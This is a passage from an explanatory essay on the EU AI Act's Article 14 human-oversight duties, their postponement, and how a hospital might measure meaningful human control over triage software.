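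Article 14's weakness is that it requires the conditions for good oversight but no particular result. For example, it doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A company might try to satisfy the provision on automation bias with an on-screen warning, but there is little reason to expect that to be enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that even explaining a program's advice does not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increases people's trust in wrong advice. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations often assume an organisational chart is sufficient evidence of authority. A chart can show that a nurse reports to a manager, but not whether she can change a priority during a night shift.

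Article 14 is most specific about identifying people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can easily check this. The law allows exceptions for police, border control, migration and asylum where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Triage software and other uses on the high-risk list now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. A company that has put a system on the market by the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The hospital could therefore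 buy triage software in 2028 that was not designed to comply with Article 14. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. Until the rest appear, companies have no harmonised test for human oversight that would give them a legal presumption of compliance.

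### What anyone can measure now

The hospital can already measure several parts of meaningful human control, but not all of them:

| What the definitions require | What the hospital can measure | How far this settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Seconds available per patient, compared with seconds a careful check takes | Almost completely |
| Authority | Whether nurses can change any priority, and what happens to those who often do | Mostly |
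| Information | Whether nurses have evidence that does not come from the software | Mostly |
| Understanding of the system | Whether nurses can predict its known weaknesses | Partly: nobody can test for unknown ones |
| Awareness of responsibility | What people say in interviews, and whether records match | Partly |
| Response to a particular moral reason | Whether the priority changes when only that reason changes | Well, for that reason |
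| Response to all the relevant moral reasons | Nothing that would cover them all | Not yet |

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose using a questionnaire to measure how much control people feel they have. This is easy to do, but it is a poor substitute for the other measures. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants became more confident without becoming more accurate. A hospital should compare each nurse's confidence with how many planted errors she catches, and worry most about nurses who are very confident and miss many.

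Tracking is difficult to test partly because the relevant facts can combine in too many ways. If ten yes-or-no facts about a patient matter, testers need 1,024 cases to cover every combination, and with 20 facts they need more than a million. They can test a sample, but the software may respond properly to pain and to age separately and still go wrong for elderly patients in severe pain.

A larger difficulty is deciding which reasons count. Doctors may agree that a failing pulse should affect a patient's priority and that wealth should not, but disagree about whether a parent with small children should go before someone who lives alone. The hospital can usefully test whether the software follows one answer, but the test does not show that the answer is right. Asking staff afterwards whether a decision was appropriate has the same limitation, and patients might judge the decision differently.

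The hospital can improve its list of reasons by asking patients and nurses what earlier lists left out, investigating cases that went badly, and using Leveson's hazard analysis to find situations in which a late or wrong priority would be dangerous. But it can never prove that the list is complete. Software could pass every test on the list and still give low priority to people who describe severe pain in mild words, because nobody thought to include such patients. When a company states that its software tracks the relevant moral reasons, a buyer should ask which reasons it tested and who chose them.
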